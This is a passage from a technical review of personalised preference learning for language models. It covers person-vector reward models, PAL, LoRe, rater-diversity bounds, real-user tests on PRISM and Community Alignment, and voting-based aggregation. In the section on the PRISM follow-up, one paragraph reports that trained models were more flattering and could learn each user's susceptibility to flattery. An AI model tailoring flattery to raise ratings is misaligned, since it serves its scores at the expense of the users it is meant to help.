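The first two terms are the log-probabilities of her two choices. The third penalizes large weights, which would otherwise grow without limit because doubling them makes both choices more probable. With β = 0.25, the best weights are about (1.04, 1.04), which give a 74% probability that she picks C over either alternative. If she then picks A over B, the weights move to about (1.37, 0.84). C is still her predicted favourite, but her estimated weight on brevity is now larger than her weight on warmth.

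When the features are fixed, fitting a person's weights is ordinary logistic regression. The objective has a single peak, so the fit cannot get stuck at a poor solution. Learning the features and weights together is harder because the model multiplies one unknown by another. Shenfeld and colleagues found that results varied a lot between training runs unless the runs started from a rough factorisation of the table of who chose what.

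They also choose the questions. If Δ is the difference in features between two answers, their method looks for the pair with the largest

√(Δᵀ H⁻¹ Δ), where H = Σ σ′(w · Δ_s) Δ_s Δ_sᵀ + βI.

The sum runs over the questions the person has already answered, and σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. H is large in directions that earlier answers have measured well, so the formula gives higher scores to questions about what is still uncertain. After Leila's first two choices, asking her to choose between A and B scores 3.0, while repeating either earlier question scores 1.8. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

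Shenfeld and colleagues then tried the method on 28 volunteers, using features learned from simulated users. Each volunteer first made 15 choices to set their weights. They then made another 15 choices, each between a standard GPT-4o answer and a personalised version of it. The volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57–77%). But no volunteer saw answers tailored to somebody else, so some of the gain may come from qualities most people like.

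### Where the features come from

Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind replace the last layer of a small language model with d outputs, which become the features. Each comparison in the training data carries an anonymous label for the rater who made it. Gradient descent adjusts the network and that rater's weights together to make the rater's choice more probable. If one rater keeps picking long answers and another keeps picking short ones, the network can fit both only if its features contain something like length.

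A pooled model is less likely to learn such features. When the researchers kept a pooled model's network and fitted new last-layer weights for each user, ten choices raised accuracy only from 62.6% to 62.9%. With 32 features learned from labelled raters, ten choices gave 70.5%. Part of the difference may be due to the number of weights to fit, since the pooled model's last layer has 1,024.

### More raters or more comparisons

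Barreto and colleagues' case for adding raters, rather than more comparisons from the same raters, rests on a bound on how far a model's training loss can be from its loss on the whole population. For a model fixed in advance, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ).

Each of m raters supplies n comparisons. V_within measures how much the loss varies across one person's comparisons, and V_between measures how much the average loss varies from person to person. Collecting more comparisons from each rater shrinks only the V_within term.

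Suppose the loss runs from 0 to 1, V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and δ is 5%.

| Raters | Comparisons from each | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 0.062 |
| 60 | unlimited | 0.061 |
| 600 | 10 | 0.015 |

The first and last rows use the same 6,000 comparisons, but spreading them over ten times as many raters reduces the gap by three-quarters. (A second bound, for a model chosen by training, has the same form with a larger g.) The bound requires the raters to be a random sample of the eventual users, so it would not hold for pensioners if the 600 raters were all students.

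### People unlike any rater

To test the method on new people, Barreto and colleagues simulated users who each like or dislike each of 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length, its share of adverbs and how often neighbouring words alliterate. This gives 8,192 combinations. The model never received the 13 properties and had to learn its own features from the choices of 60 raters. The researchers then tested it on 500 other users, only about one in twenty of whom would share an exact combination with any rater.

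| Choices from the new user | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8 |
| 3 | 57.5 |
| 5 | 58.9 |
| 10 | 70.5 |
| 30 | 76.6 |
| 90 | 79.0 |

The model can therefore work for people whose combination of tastes was absent from training, but each individual like and dislike was common among the raters. A user who cared about a fourteenth property that no rater had an opinion on would probably benefit much less.

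Two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given ten of a user's choices in the prompt. However, few real people choose answers by alliteration, and the models may have picked the answers they would normally rate higher.

A more realistic test used eight public reward models as stand-ins for groups of people, since each had learned from human choices. The system trained on seven and adapted to the eighth using 50 of its choices. It matched or beat the pooled model in most cases, as it did with ten reward models on a second dataset. The researchers had removed the pairs on which at most two reward models disagreed with the majority, and this filtering favours a personal model.

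With five choices or fewer, the personal model scored below the pooled model's 62.6%. New users therefore need a better starting point, which a system can learn from earlier users. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) simulated a tutor with six teaching styles, such as rigorous proofs or worked examples. Each student asks 24 questions and picks one of two answers to each. The system fits seven weights per student, one for each style and one for how well a style suits the question. It starts from a mixture of typical weights learned from earlier students.

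This cut the avoidable loss, the shortfall from the best two answers available, by 44–48% compared with showing two random styles. The best fixed weights for each student, chosen in hindsight, would have cut it by nearly twice as much. Language models played the students, so the experiment tests how quickly the system learns, not whether real students have such stable tastes.

### Mixtures of prototypes

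With linear weights, more of a good thing is always better. If Maria likes brevity, her ideal answer has no words at all. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, a different team from the one behind MSRD, start instead from the ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. Each person has an ideal point a in the space of answers, and the score falls with the squared distance from it:

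r(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a)‖², where a = w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K.

Everyone shares the network f, which places answers in the space, and the prototypes, which are the points p₁ to p_K. Each person has their own weights, which are non-negative and add up to 1. Suppose length is all that matters and the prototypes are 50 and 250 words. Someone with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 then has an ideal length of 100 words, so they prefer an answer of 120 words to one of 60.

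A second version, which produced most of the published results, replaces distance with an inner product:

r(x, y) = Σ w_k ⟨f(y), g_k(x)⟩.

Here g_k(x) encodes the preferences that prototype k represents for answers to prompt x. This is the same linear model with a restriction on the weights, where each feature measures how well an answer matches one prototype.

A new person needs only K numbers, however large the space is. For the distance version with a linear f, Chen and colleagues prove that the extra error for a new person is at most of the order of

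√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m),

leaving out logarithms. D is the number of dimensions, N the number of people in training and m the number of choices the new person makes. Only the second term depends on the newcomer, who has to supply choices in proportion to K rather than D.

PAL did very well on summaries of Reddit posts, where the researchers had assigned one group of users to always prefer the longer summary and another the shorter. With two prototypes, it predicted 92.8% of choices by people in the training data and 91.6% by new people, using ten choices from each new person. An earlier personalised method scored 91.0% and 55.3%. That method treats all new people alike, so the gap on new people mostly shows the value of having those ten choices. The test was also limited because length preference was the only thing to learn about each person.

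On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of real people's choices between generated images, PAL scored 70.0%, and the best earlier model trained on the same data scored 68.0%. This gain did not come from personalisation, because PAL beat that model even with a single prototype, which gives everybody the same ideal. Chen and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement had been removed by strict instructions to raters and by the large share of the data that comes from a few people. When they added artificial disagreement by tinting some images red or blue and inventing a group that liked each colour, PAL scored 95.2% and a pooled model 75.4%.

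Restricting the weights also limits which preferences a model can represent. With prototypes at 50 and 250 words, no mixture can represent someone who wants 400. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL cannot serve people who fall outside the range of its prototypes. With non-negative weights, a model also cannot represent one person disliking a feature that another likes. On constructed users, Eldagla and colleagues found that a linear model with one feature scored 51% when weights had to be non-negative and 89% when they could be negative. Adding a second feature removed the difference, because it could be the opposite of the first.

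Shenfeld and colleagues compared their linear model with two other methods, VPL and PAL, on simulated users who each had two preferences, such as for concise or formal answers. With ten choices from each user, a judge preferred the linear model's answers to unpersonalised ones 83% of the time, compared with 80% for VPL and 59% for PAL.

### When users differ enough to learn from

If everybody wants the same mix of brevity and warmth, their choices cannot teach a network to tell the two apart. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, turns this into a condition on the users' weights. The simplest version is that the matrix

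G = E[w wᵀ]

has full rank, where E is the average over users. Suppose the network's features for some answer are wrong by a vector e. User h's score for that answer is then wrong by w_h · e, and the average squared error over all users is eᵀGe. If G has full rank, this is positive for every e other than zero, so any mistake in the features affects somebody's choices.

With equal numbers of users like Maria and Tom, G has rows (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), so it has full rank. If everyone's weights were (1, 1), every entry of G would be 1. An error of e = (1, −1), which credits an answer with too much brevity and too little warmth, would then give eᵀGe = 0, and no amount of data from these users would reveal it.

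Such an error does no harm while all the users have weights of (1, 1), since their scores are still right. Kang's full condition therefore considers only errors that change what the system recommends. Let D(r) be the smallest average of eᵀGe over all wrong models that give every user nearly the right weights, to within a distance r, but still recommend answers that are worse by at least a fixed amount. The condition is

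lim inf D(r) > 0 as r → 0.

In words, a model that makes bad recommendations must also make noticeably wrong predictions about somebody's choices.

Kang proves that if this holds, a simple learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. The learner repeatedly fits the model to all the choices so far and favours the answers the model currently scores highest. Regret is the value lost by recommending worse answers than each user's best one. If the condition fails, total regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds for any learner in a broad class, so mistakes become rarer but never stop.

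The second half of this result may never apply. Kang assumes that the possible models form a closed and bounded set and that each user's best answer beats the runner-up by a fixed margin. If two models have nearly the same weights and predict nearly the same choices, their scores are nearly the same. Once the scores differ by less than half the margin, both models recommend the same answers, so the condition seems always to hold under these assumptions. Kang's theorem on learning from a fixed dataset does not require it. Kang's simulation, with ten users and ten features, levelled off as predicted, but it had no comparison population with too little diversity.

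The practical risk is clearer for newcomers, whom the theorems do not cover. If all the raters had weights of (1, 1), the network could learn a single feature, brevity plus warmth, and predict their choices perfectly. It would then be unable to represent Maria's preferences when she joined.

### Why a single weight is not a trait

It is tempting to read a person's vector like a personality profile. Barreto and colleagues encourage this by describing each learned feature as a criterion that people use and each weight as how much a person values it. But the data do not determine the individual features. For any invertible matrix R,

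w · φ = (R⁻ᵀw) · (Rφ),

where R⁻ᵀ is the inverse of R, transposed. Transforming everybody's weights to match the new features leaves every prediction unchanged.

For example, the network could replace brevity and warmth with their sum and their difference. Answer A, at (3, 0), moves to (3, 3). Maria's weights change from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and Tom's from (−1, 1) to (0, −1). Maria still scores A at 3 and Tom at −3. But someone who read Tom's first weight as a trait would conclude that he dislikes something when the weight is −1, and that he is indifferent to it when the weight is 0.

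Distances between people are also unreliable, because they depend on how the network scales each feature. Suppose Nina dislikes brevity and has weights of (−1, 0). She is at a distance of 1 from Tom and 2 from Maria. If the network measures brevity on a scale ten times as large, the weights on it shrink to a tenth. Nina is now 0.2 from Maria and 1 from Tom, so her nearest neighbour is the person who wants the exact opposite. Grouping people by their raw vectors can therefore produce meaningless groups.

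Shenfeld and colleagues penalise large weights, which makes training more stable but still allows rotations, because a rotation does not change a vector's length. PAL's restriction rules out more alternatives, but it determines the prototypes and weights uniquely only if some people's preferences match the prototypes exactly. For example, if everyone's ideal response length is between 100 and 200 words, prototypes at 100 and 200 fit as well as prototypes at 50 and 250, but give the same people different weights.

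Eldagla and colleagues point out that a suitable R can align a single feature arbitrarily closely with any named concept. They therefore report only quantities that R cannot change, such as the combined direction Vw_u in which a person's reward increases. When they need separate axes, they calculate them from how people's rewards differ. Shenfeld and colleagues similarly had GPT-4 label the main axes of variation in their simulated data, and some labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", matched preferences they had built into the data.

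A safer way to find out whether Maria values brevity is to give the model a long and a short version of the same answer and compare the scores it predicts for her. The difference in scores doesn't depend on which features the network learned.

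## Tests on real annotators: does the personal part predict anything?

Most users in experiments on personalised chatbots are invented, like Maria and Tom. Researchers give each user a rule for choosing answers, or ask a language model to play a person with certain preferences. These experiments show whether a method can find differences that the researchers put there, but not whether a few dozen choices by a real person contain personal differences large enough to find.

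### Users who are built to differ

In the tutoring experiment by Puech and colleagues, every simulated student had a hidden preference profile for the system to discover. *UPSHIFT* (2026) describes a method that steers a language model by adding a direction, meant to represent one user's preferences, to its internal activations. For simulated users, steering with the user's own direction scored 32 to 105 Elo points higher than steering with other users' directions, which corresponds to winning about 55% to 65% of comparisons.

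Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) built the simulated users in *LoRe* from ten public reward models. Each user's score for an answer is a weighted average of the ten models' scores. The LoRe method is the linear model, except that a person's weights on the shared features cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Given nine choices from each new user, LoRe correctly predicted 93.3% of choices in the most varied population, compared with 86.4% for a pooled model.

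Such users are much easier to learn from than people. Their choices are always consistent. Each comparison paired the user's highest-scored answer out of eight with the lowest-scored, so none of the choices was close. Their preferences are also weighted averages of reward models, which is the kind of preference LoRe can represent.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

A test on real people needs data that record who made each choice. PRISM, which Nam and colleagues used to test their written summaries, is one such dataset. *PRISM-X*, a follow-up study by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes how it was collected. In 2023, 1,500 people recruited online filled in a survey about themselves, wrote a few sentences about how they wanted an AI system to behave, and then talked to chatbots. After the opening message, each person rated up to four answers from different models on a slider from "Terrible"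 to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the model they had rated highest, which gave two answers at each later turn. This produced 68,371 ratings from 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

Two features of PRISM make individual tastes hard to detect. The researchers told the models to answer in fewer than 50 words, which removed much of the variation in length and detail that people might disagree about. Participants also wrote their own messages, so two people rarely judged the same pair of answers. If one person prefers a cautious answer about vaccines and another prefers a blunt answer about football, we can't tell whether they would disagree about either question.

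Community Alignment is larger, with 15,000 participants in five countries. Some of them made hundreds of comparisons each, so a person vector has a better chance of predicting that person's choices.

### A ten-point gain from four choices

The published results for LoRe on real people looked impressive. The table shows the percentage of held-out choices that each model predicted correctly on PRISM and on a set of Reddit summaries judged by 40 paid workers. All the models used the same frozen network.

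| Model | PRISM, people in training | PRISM, new people | Reddit, people in training | Reddit, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 58.8 | 57.3 | 56.3 | 57.3 |
| Pooled model | 64.0 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| VPL | 64.6 | 58.2 | 63.4 | 62.7 |
| PAL | 70.8 | 59.0 | 64.4 | 63.8 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 71.0 | 66.2 | 66.7 |

For new people on PRISM, LoRe beat the pooled model by 10 percentage points, which is surprising because it had fewer than four choices from each of them on average. On Reddit, it had 50 choices from each new worker and beat the pooled model by 2.4 points.

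Eldagla and colleagues found a fault when they ran the code that Bose and colleagues had released. The code stored the answer a person chose as ordinary text and the rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answer reached the network with square brackets, quotation marks and commas around it. A model could therefore predict the choice just by picking the answer without brackets. This worked equally well on held-out data, because the rejected answers there had the same brackets.

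The code reached a held-out accuracy of about 98% when a fault made it format the two answers differently. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers the same way, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model. They also found that the baseline was wrong, because the code had used part of an internal layer instead of the existing model's scoring weights.

Eldagla and colleagues report that the preprocessing fault appears to have affected the published accuracies, based on correspondence with LoRe's developers. It is still unclear why the published figure was 71% when the fault gives 98%. Brackets are unrelated to personal taste, so a pooled model should have learned to spot them as easily as LoRe did, but the published pooled model scored only about 62%. The published experiments may have used a somewhat different version of the code. Eldagla and colleagues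 did not rerun the Reddit test, so they neither confirm nor refute its smaller gain.

Any later study that prepared PRISM with the same code would have the same fault. An obvious sign would be near-perfect accuracy for both personal and pooled models. Nam and colleagues' results on PRISM don't show this, since all their models scored between about 60% and 63%. A study that tries to beat LoRe's published 71% has a different problem, because that target is probably too high.

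### Taking the personal part away

Eldagla and colleagues then applied their own method, Reward Basis Decomposition, which adds a personal deviation for each person to a shared set of weights. Setting the deviations to zero after training shows what personalisation contributes.

The Community Alignment test used 200 people who had written in English and made at least 50 usable comparisons each, with a median of 225. The full model predicted about 67% of held-out choices, 3 percentage points more than the existing reward model. Removing the personal part lowered accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points, less than the standard deviation of 0.19 points between training runs. The improvement therefore came from the part of the model that everyone shared.

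LoRe did worse than the existing reward model on the same data. It fitted 99.5% of the training choices but predicted only 61% of the held-out ones, so it had mostly memorised its examples. The better of the two methods had simply overfitted less, which could easily have been mistaken for better personalisation.

A penalty in the training objective keeps the personal deviations small, and it might have hidden a real effect. Tuning had selected the largest penalty available, although accuracy barely differed between settings. Eldagla and colleagues therefore repeated the test with nine penalty settings, including no penalty, and the personal part never helped. It also didn't help for the 37 people who had each made at least 250 comparisons.

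They also tested new people: they fitted the shared features and shared weights to 140 people, froze both, and then fitted only a personal deviation for each of 60 others.

| Choices from each new person | Shared part only (%) | With personal part (%) | Change, with standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6 | 65.4 | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 65.5 | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6 | 66.3 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
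| 50 | 66.6 | 66.1 | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The drop with five choices (0.0124 before rounding) is about as large as the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence that adapting to five choices does harm. But there is no sign of a benefit at any number of choices.

On PRISM, Eldagla and colleagues compared predictions made with a person's own weights to those made with the weights of another person chosen at random. Accuracy was about the same either way, as it was on Community Alignment. This swap is a stricter test than a comparison with the existing reward model because it changes only whose weights the fitted model uses.

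### How general the shared part is

Within Community Alignment, it hardly matters which people the shared part is fitted to. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 participants into two halves and fitted the shared part to each half separately. The version fitted to one half predicted 67.0% of the other half's choices, compared with 67.2% for the version fitted to that other half itself.

The choice of dataset for fitting the shared part matters a good deal. A shared part fitted to PRISM predicted only 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, fewer than the existing reward model (63.6%) and far fewer than a shared part fitted to Community Alignment itself (70.5% in that run). The datasets differ in their people, questions and chatbots, so it is impossible to tell which difference is responsible. But a developer who relied on PRISM alone to learn what "people in general" want would have served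 the Community Alignment participants worse than one who kept the existing reward model.

It is also hard to say what the shared part rewards. Eldagla and colleagues compared it with directions for named concepts, such as confidence. To find each direction, they had a language model write pairs of answers that differed only in that concept. The shared part aligned weakly with seven of eleven concepts, including confidence, helpfulness and fluency. However, the directions depended on which language model wrote the pairs. Two models given identical instructions produced directions for "repetition" that partly opposed each other (cosine −0.25).

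### Planted differences

A method that finds no personal differences may be unable to detect any. To check this, Eldagla and colleagues ran two tests in which they knew differences existed.

In the first, 60 simulated users judged the same collection of 1,200 answers. Each user liked some qualities and disliked others, and users disagreed about which answer was better in 37% of the pairs they compared. In one run, a single set of weights for all users predicted 52.2% of choices, while each user's own weights predicted 91.1%. Over four runs, a user's own weights predicted their choices better than another user's weights did, by an average of 40 percentage points.

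For the second test, they randomly divided the participants in the real PRISM data into two groups. They then altered the numbers representing each pair of answers so that the groups had opposite preferences along one chosen direction. The model's accuracy was 54% without this added difference and 83% with it, using only 15 pairs from each person. PRISM therefore contains enough data per person for the model to detect a difference of this size.

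But even the weakest signal tested was very large. The network represents each answer as a vector of 4,096 numbers, and this signal was half as long as the typical difference between two answers. If those differences pointed in random directions, any one direction would account for about 1/64 of their length (1/√4096), and the planted signal was about 32 times that. The comparison is rough because real embeddings are not random in this way. Still, Eldagla and colleagues tested nothing between this signal and no signal, so a taste of ordinary strength might go unnoticed.

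Both tests also planted the preference directly in the numbers that the frozen network produces, so they don't show whether those numbers contain the qualities that real people disagree about. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because the network was a reward model trained without regard to who chose what. Barreto and colleagues gained almost nothing from personal weights on the features of such a network, and far more once the network had learned its features from choices labelled by rater. Eldagla and colleagues also learned features from choices labelled by person, but only as linear combinations of the frozen network's numbers.

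### The same people, two years later

Giving people a personalised chatbot and asking whether they like it is a more direct test than predicting their old choices. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM participants back for such a test, and 530 people from 52 countries took part.

Two versions of Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model, were trained on the PRISM ratings. One learned from everyone's ratings without information about who gave them. The other had a vector for each participant, which combines a set of shared components into ten "soft tokens", lists of numbers in the form the network uses for words. These tokens are placed before the conversation, like the start of a prompt. Training used each participant's own tokens and also a generic set that could be used for people outside the training data.

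Each participant compared these two models with the original Llama and with a fourth model whose prompt described the participant. The description contained either demographic details or a longer profile that GPT-4o had written from the participant's PRISM data. Nobody was told which model was which. In each of four rounds, participants sent one message to all four models and picked the best answer. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

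| Model | Chosen after the first answer (%) | Rating compared with the original | Weekly price compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal tokens | 31.8 | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled ratings | 28.5 | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Original Llama | 22.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Training on everyone's ratings, with no personal information, produced three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. Adding personal tokens raised ratings by another 1.5 points out of 100, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.035 after correcting for multiple comparisons). The tokens' advantage in first choices was marginally significant (p = 0.054), and the two trained models did not differ significantly when participants ranked the four complete conversations.

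This result is slightly more favourable to person vectors than those of Eldagla and colleagues, but it leaves room for doubt. No participant tried a model with somebody else's tokens, so the small advantage may come partly from the different training method, which would benefit everyone whatever tokens they had. On the other hand, the vectors were two years old, and people's tastes may have changed, although 92% of participants agreed that what they wrote in 2023 about how an AI system should behave still reflected their preferences.

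Participants partly rewarded length. The two trained models wrote longer first answers than the original Llama (about 355 characters against 306), and each extra 100 characters raised the odds that participants would choose an answer by 57%. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the model with personal tokens kept a significant advantage over the original, but the pooled model lost much of its advantage. The model with a written description gave the shortest answers, which largely explains why it did so badly.

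Another language model judged the trained models to be more flattering as well, and more inclined to present themselves as a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with these traits, even when length was held constant. A personalised model that learns from ratings could therefore learn how much flattery each person responds to, which would improve its predictions but might leave the person worse off.

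### Asking a language model to play the participants

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with simulated participants. GPT-4o played each person, using that person's demographic details and what they had written about their values and the AI behaviour they wanted. In one version, it read the person's real conversations and ranked the four models. In another, it held its own conversations before ranking the models.

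Averaged over everyone, the simulated strength of preference for each model correlated almost perfectly with participants' actual preferences (0.99 for the first version and 0.98 for the second). The simulation predicted individuals' preferences poorly. GPT-4o identified a person's favourite model 40.1% of the time when it read their conversations and 32.3% when it held its own, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on the favourite more often, 68.8% of the time.

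Simulated users are thus most reliable on averages, but a test of personalisation needs them to be accurate about individuals. In the simulation that used real conversations, the pooled model even did better than the one with personal tokens. A researcher who had run only that simulation would have concluded that personal tokens made the model worse.

Automatic judges have a similar weakness. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, collected human ratings of how well answers were personalised and found that the scores of trained reward models correlated only modestly with those ratings. A high score from such a model is therefore weak evidence that an answer would please the person it was meant for.

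### Evidence for larger differences

Other studies suggest that knowing the user helps considerably. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Zervas, 2026) estimated users' preferences and used them to choose among answers that different language models had already written. Compared with always using the model with the highest average utility, choosing by the prompt alone had a predicted win rate of 54%, and choosing by both the prompt and the user's preferences had a predicted win rate of 65%.

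These win rates are calculated from estimated preferences, not observed choices, and errors in the estimates can inflate them. Suppose everybody finds answers A and B equally good, but by chance the estimates show half the users picking B 65% of the time and the other half picking it 35% of the time. A system that gives B to the first half and A to the second has a predicted win rate of 57.5% against always giving A, counting ties as half. Its true win rate is 50%. Using separate sets of user choices for routing and for evaluation would prevent this, and showing people the selected answers would be better still.

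Even with accurate estimates, routing should benefit more from a weak preference than prediction does. Prediction involves identifying which of two given answers someone chose, while routing can search a larger set for the answer that suits them best. If the values a person places on answers are normally distributed, the best of two answers is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. The same modest information about someone's taste is therefore more useful when there are more answers to choose from.

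Zervas also found that describing the user's preferences in the prompt worked about as well as routing, and that combining the two worked better. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, a description in the prompt made people like the model less. The studies differ in who judged the answers, and the models given a description in Kirk and colleagues' experiment wrote shorter answers than the others. The description's content may also matter, since a model can follow an instruction like "prefers short answers with examples" but not a person's age and occupation.

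*Personalized Benchmarking* uses the votes of 115 active Chatbot Arena users to compare each user's ranking of language models with the ranking from everyone's votes. With Bradley–Terry scores, the correlation between the two averaged 0.04 and was close to zero or negative for 57% of users. With Elo ratings for the same users, it averaged 0.43.

Such a large gap between the two ways of scoring suggests that much of the disagreement is noise. Each user casts only a few votes on each of many models, so a few chance wins can change that user's ranking. If noise made up three-quarters of the variation in each user's scores, the average correlation with the overall ranking would be about 0.5 even if all users had identical tastes. A better test would split each user's votes in half and check whether one half predicts the other better than the overall ranking does.

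Outside chatbots, individual tastes clearly help to predict choices. Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues, in *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, studied six datasets of purchases and book ratings from Amazon and Goodreads. They gave GPT-5, with no further training, a user's past reviews and descriptions of the available items. Its recommendations were about as good as those of a conventional system that had learned vectors for users and items from around a million interactions. Combining the two kinds of information worked better than using either alone.

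They attribute this to what a review contains. A click on a novel records one choice, while a review that praises its slow pace and complains about its ending describes preferences that apply to many other novels. A comparison between two chatbot answers is like the click because it records a choice without the reason. A vector fitted to 15 such comparisons may predict little about a person, even if they could have explained their taste in two sentences. People also seem to prefer being asked. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated the acceptability of methods that rely on their explicit judgements at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 52 for methods that infer their preferences from other information about them.

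### How these results can all be true

Books differ from one another far more than two polite answers to the same question do. When the options are similar, a personal taste affects few choices and takes many comparisons to detect. Suppose someone picks the longer answer 60% of the time, while the rest of the population has no preference about length. In five comparisons, this person has a 32% chance of picking the shorter answer more often, which would lead the model to infer the opposite of their taste. In 50 comparisons, the chance is still about 6%. This example involves only one taste, whereas a typical model estimates several at once. These errors fit the pattern in Community Alignment, where five choices seemed to mislead the model and more choices mainly reduced the damage.

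Constructed users avoid this difficulty because a typical one picks the longer answer every time, so a single comparison reveals the taste.

The prompt may also contain some of the same information as a person vector. Someone who asks a chatbot for a Bible verse to comfort a grieving friend has already revealed something about the answer they would like. Kirk and colleagues point out that a pooled model can learn such patterns, because different people ask different questions. Removing the person vector therefore measures only what it adds to the prompt. This would make personal differences look smaller in PRISM, where people chose their own topics, than in an experiment where everybody asks the same questions. Similarly, in chess, the vector added much less once the model knew the player's rating.

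Alternatively, the personal part may improve the model's probabilities without changing its accuracy. If a person vector raises the predicted probability of someone's choice from 60% to 70%, the prediction is correct either way. Carlson found this kind of improvement in chess, where cross-entropy fell for the strongest players while accuracy stayed the same. Eldagla and colleagues report accuracy, so their results don't rule out better probabilities.

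The results also don't show that people agree with each other. The existing reward model and the shared part together still get about a third of choices in Community Alignment wrong. Some of those errors occur because people chose carelessly, which no model could predict. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people's ratings and rankings of the same four conversations agreed on roughly 79% of pairs, counting ties as half. If people are about that consistent when they compare single answers, some of the remaining errors reflect real preferences that these models miss. Those preferences may be personal, or they may be shared but depend on the question in complicated ways.

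Finally, an average over everyone can hide a benefit to a few. If a person vector raised accuracy by 10 percentage points for 2% of people and made no difference for the rest, average accuracy would rise by 0.2 points, which is about the size of the random variation between runs on Community Alignment. In that test of 200 people, 2% is four people, and they could be the ones whose preferences a pooled model serves worst.

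## From many individual models to one decision: whose preferences count

A person vector can show that two people want different things, but not what a system should do about it. A chatbot can satisfy both a user who wants short answers and one who wants long ones. But a self-driving car's rule about swerving to spare its passengers affects everybody on the street, and a chatbot's rule on explaining how to make a poison affects people who never use it. For decisions like these, somebody has to choose how to combine the preferences of everyone affected. Developers who train a pooled reward model make this choice by default, because the model ranks answers by their Borda count.

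Many decisions fall between the purely individual and the collective. Only one person reads a chatbot's advice on dealing with a noisy neighbour, but the advice also affects the neighbour.

### Three passengers and one driving style

Suppose Omar, Lucy and Ruth share a self-driving car that can have only one driving style. Two features, speed and smoothness, describe each style. Omar and Lucy care only about speed, with weights of (1, 0). Ruth cares only about smoothness, with weights of (0, 5).

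| Style (speed, smoothness) | Omar | Lucy | Ruth | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fast (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| B, smooth (0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| C, compromise (1.4, 1.4) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 7 | 9.8 | 1.4 |

The fast style beats either alternative by two votes to one, the smooth style has the highest sum, and the compromise is best for whoever does worst. More data would not help choose between these rules, because the example already assumes that everyone's vector is known perfectly. A majority vote gives each person the same say however much is at stake for them, while the sum lets Ruth's large gain outweigh two smaller losses. The worst-case rule protects the person who does worst, even if the others lose a lot.

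The worst-case rule also depends on the zero point of each person's scores, which their choices cannot reveal. Adding 10 points to all of Ruth's scores would not change her choices, but it would raise her score for the fast style to 10. The lowest score anyone gives that style would then be 3, and the worst-case rule would pick it. Giving each person's least favourite option a score of 0 fixes the zero points, but then adding a terrible option that nobody would pick can change the result.

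### A vote among 1.3 million models

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) combined individual models on a far larger scale. Their data came from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and asks whom it should kill. For example, the car might hit a wall and kill its three passengers, or swerve and kill an athlete and his dog crossing on a red light. A session has 13 such dilemmas. Altogether, 1,303,778 people made 18,254,285 choices, or about 14 each.

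The method has four steps:

1. Many people compare pairs of outcomes.
2. The system fits a vector of 23 weights to each person's choices. Twenty of the weights are for types of character, such as a pregnant woman, a female doctor or a dog. The others are for the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.
3. It averages all the vectors into one.
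4. In an emergency, the car scores its options with the average vector and picks the highest.

The system averages the models in advance because a car with a split second to act cannot run a million of them. The researchers intend the vote as a last resort, for cases where there is no technical solution and the law does not settle the matter.

Step 2 uses a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model, called Thurstone–Mosteller:

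P(x preferred to z) = Φ(β · (x − z)).

Here β is the person's vector, x and z are the features of the two outcomes, and Φ is the same bell-curve function as in distributional preference learning. The average vector gives each option the average of everyone's scores, so step 4 picks the same option as summing the scores would. With Omar, Lucy and Ruth, it would pick the smooth style.

### Why all the voting rules agree

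Voting rules often disagree, but Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of rule hardly matters under their model. If a single Thurstone–Mosteller model generates the population's rankings, the option with the highest average score wins or ties for first place under any rule that meets three conditions. The rule must treat all voters alike, treat all options alike, and never make an option lose because some voters moved it up their rankings. Most familiar rules qualify, including the Borda count and counting first choices.

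The proof compares pairs of rankings that differ only in that two options, a and b, are swapped, where a has the higher average score. In each pair, the model gives the ranking with a above b at least as high a probability as the ranking with b above a. The votes as a whole therefore favour a over b in every respect, so there is no basis for a rule that treats options alike to pick b over a.

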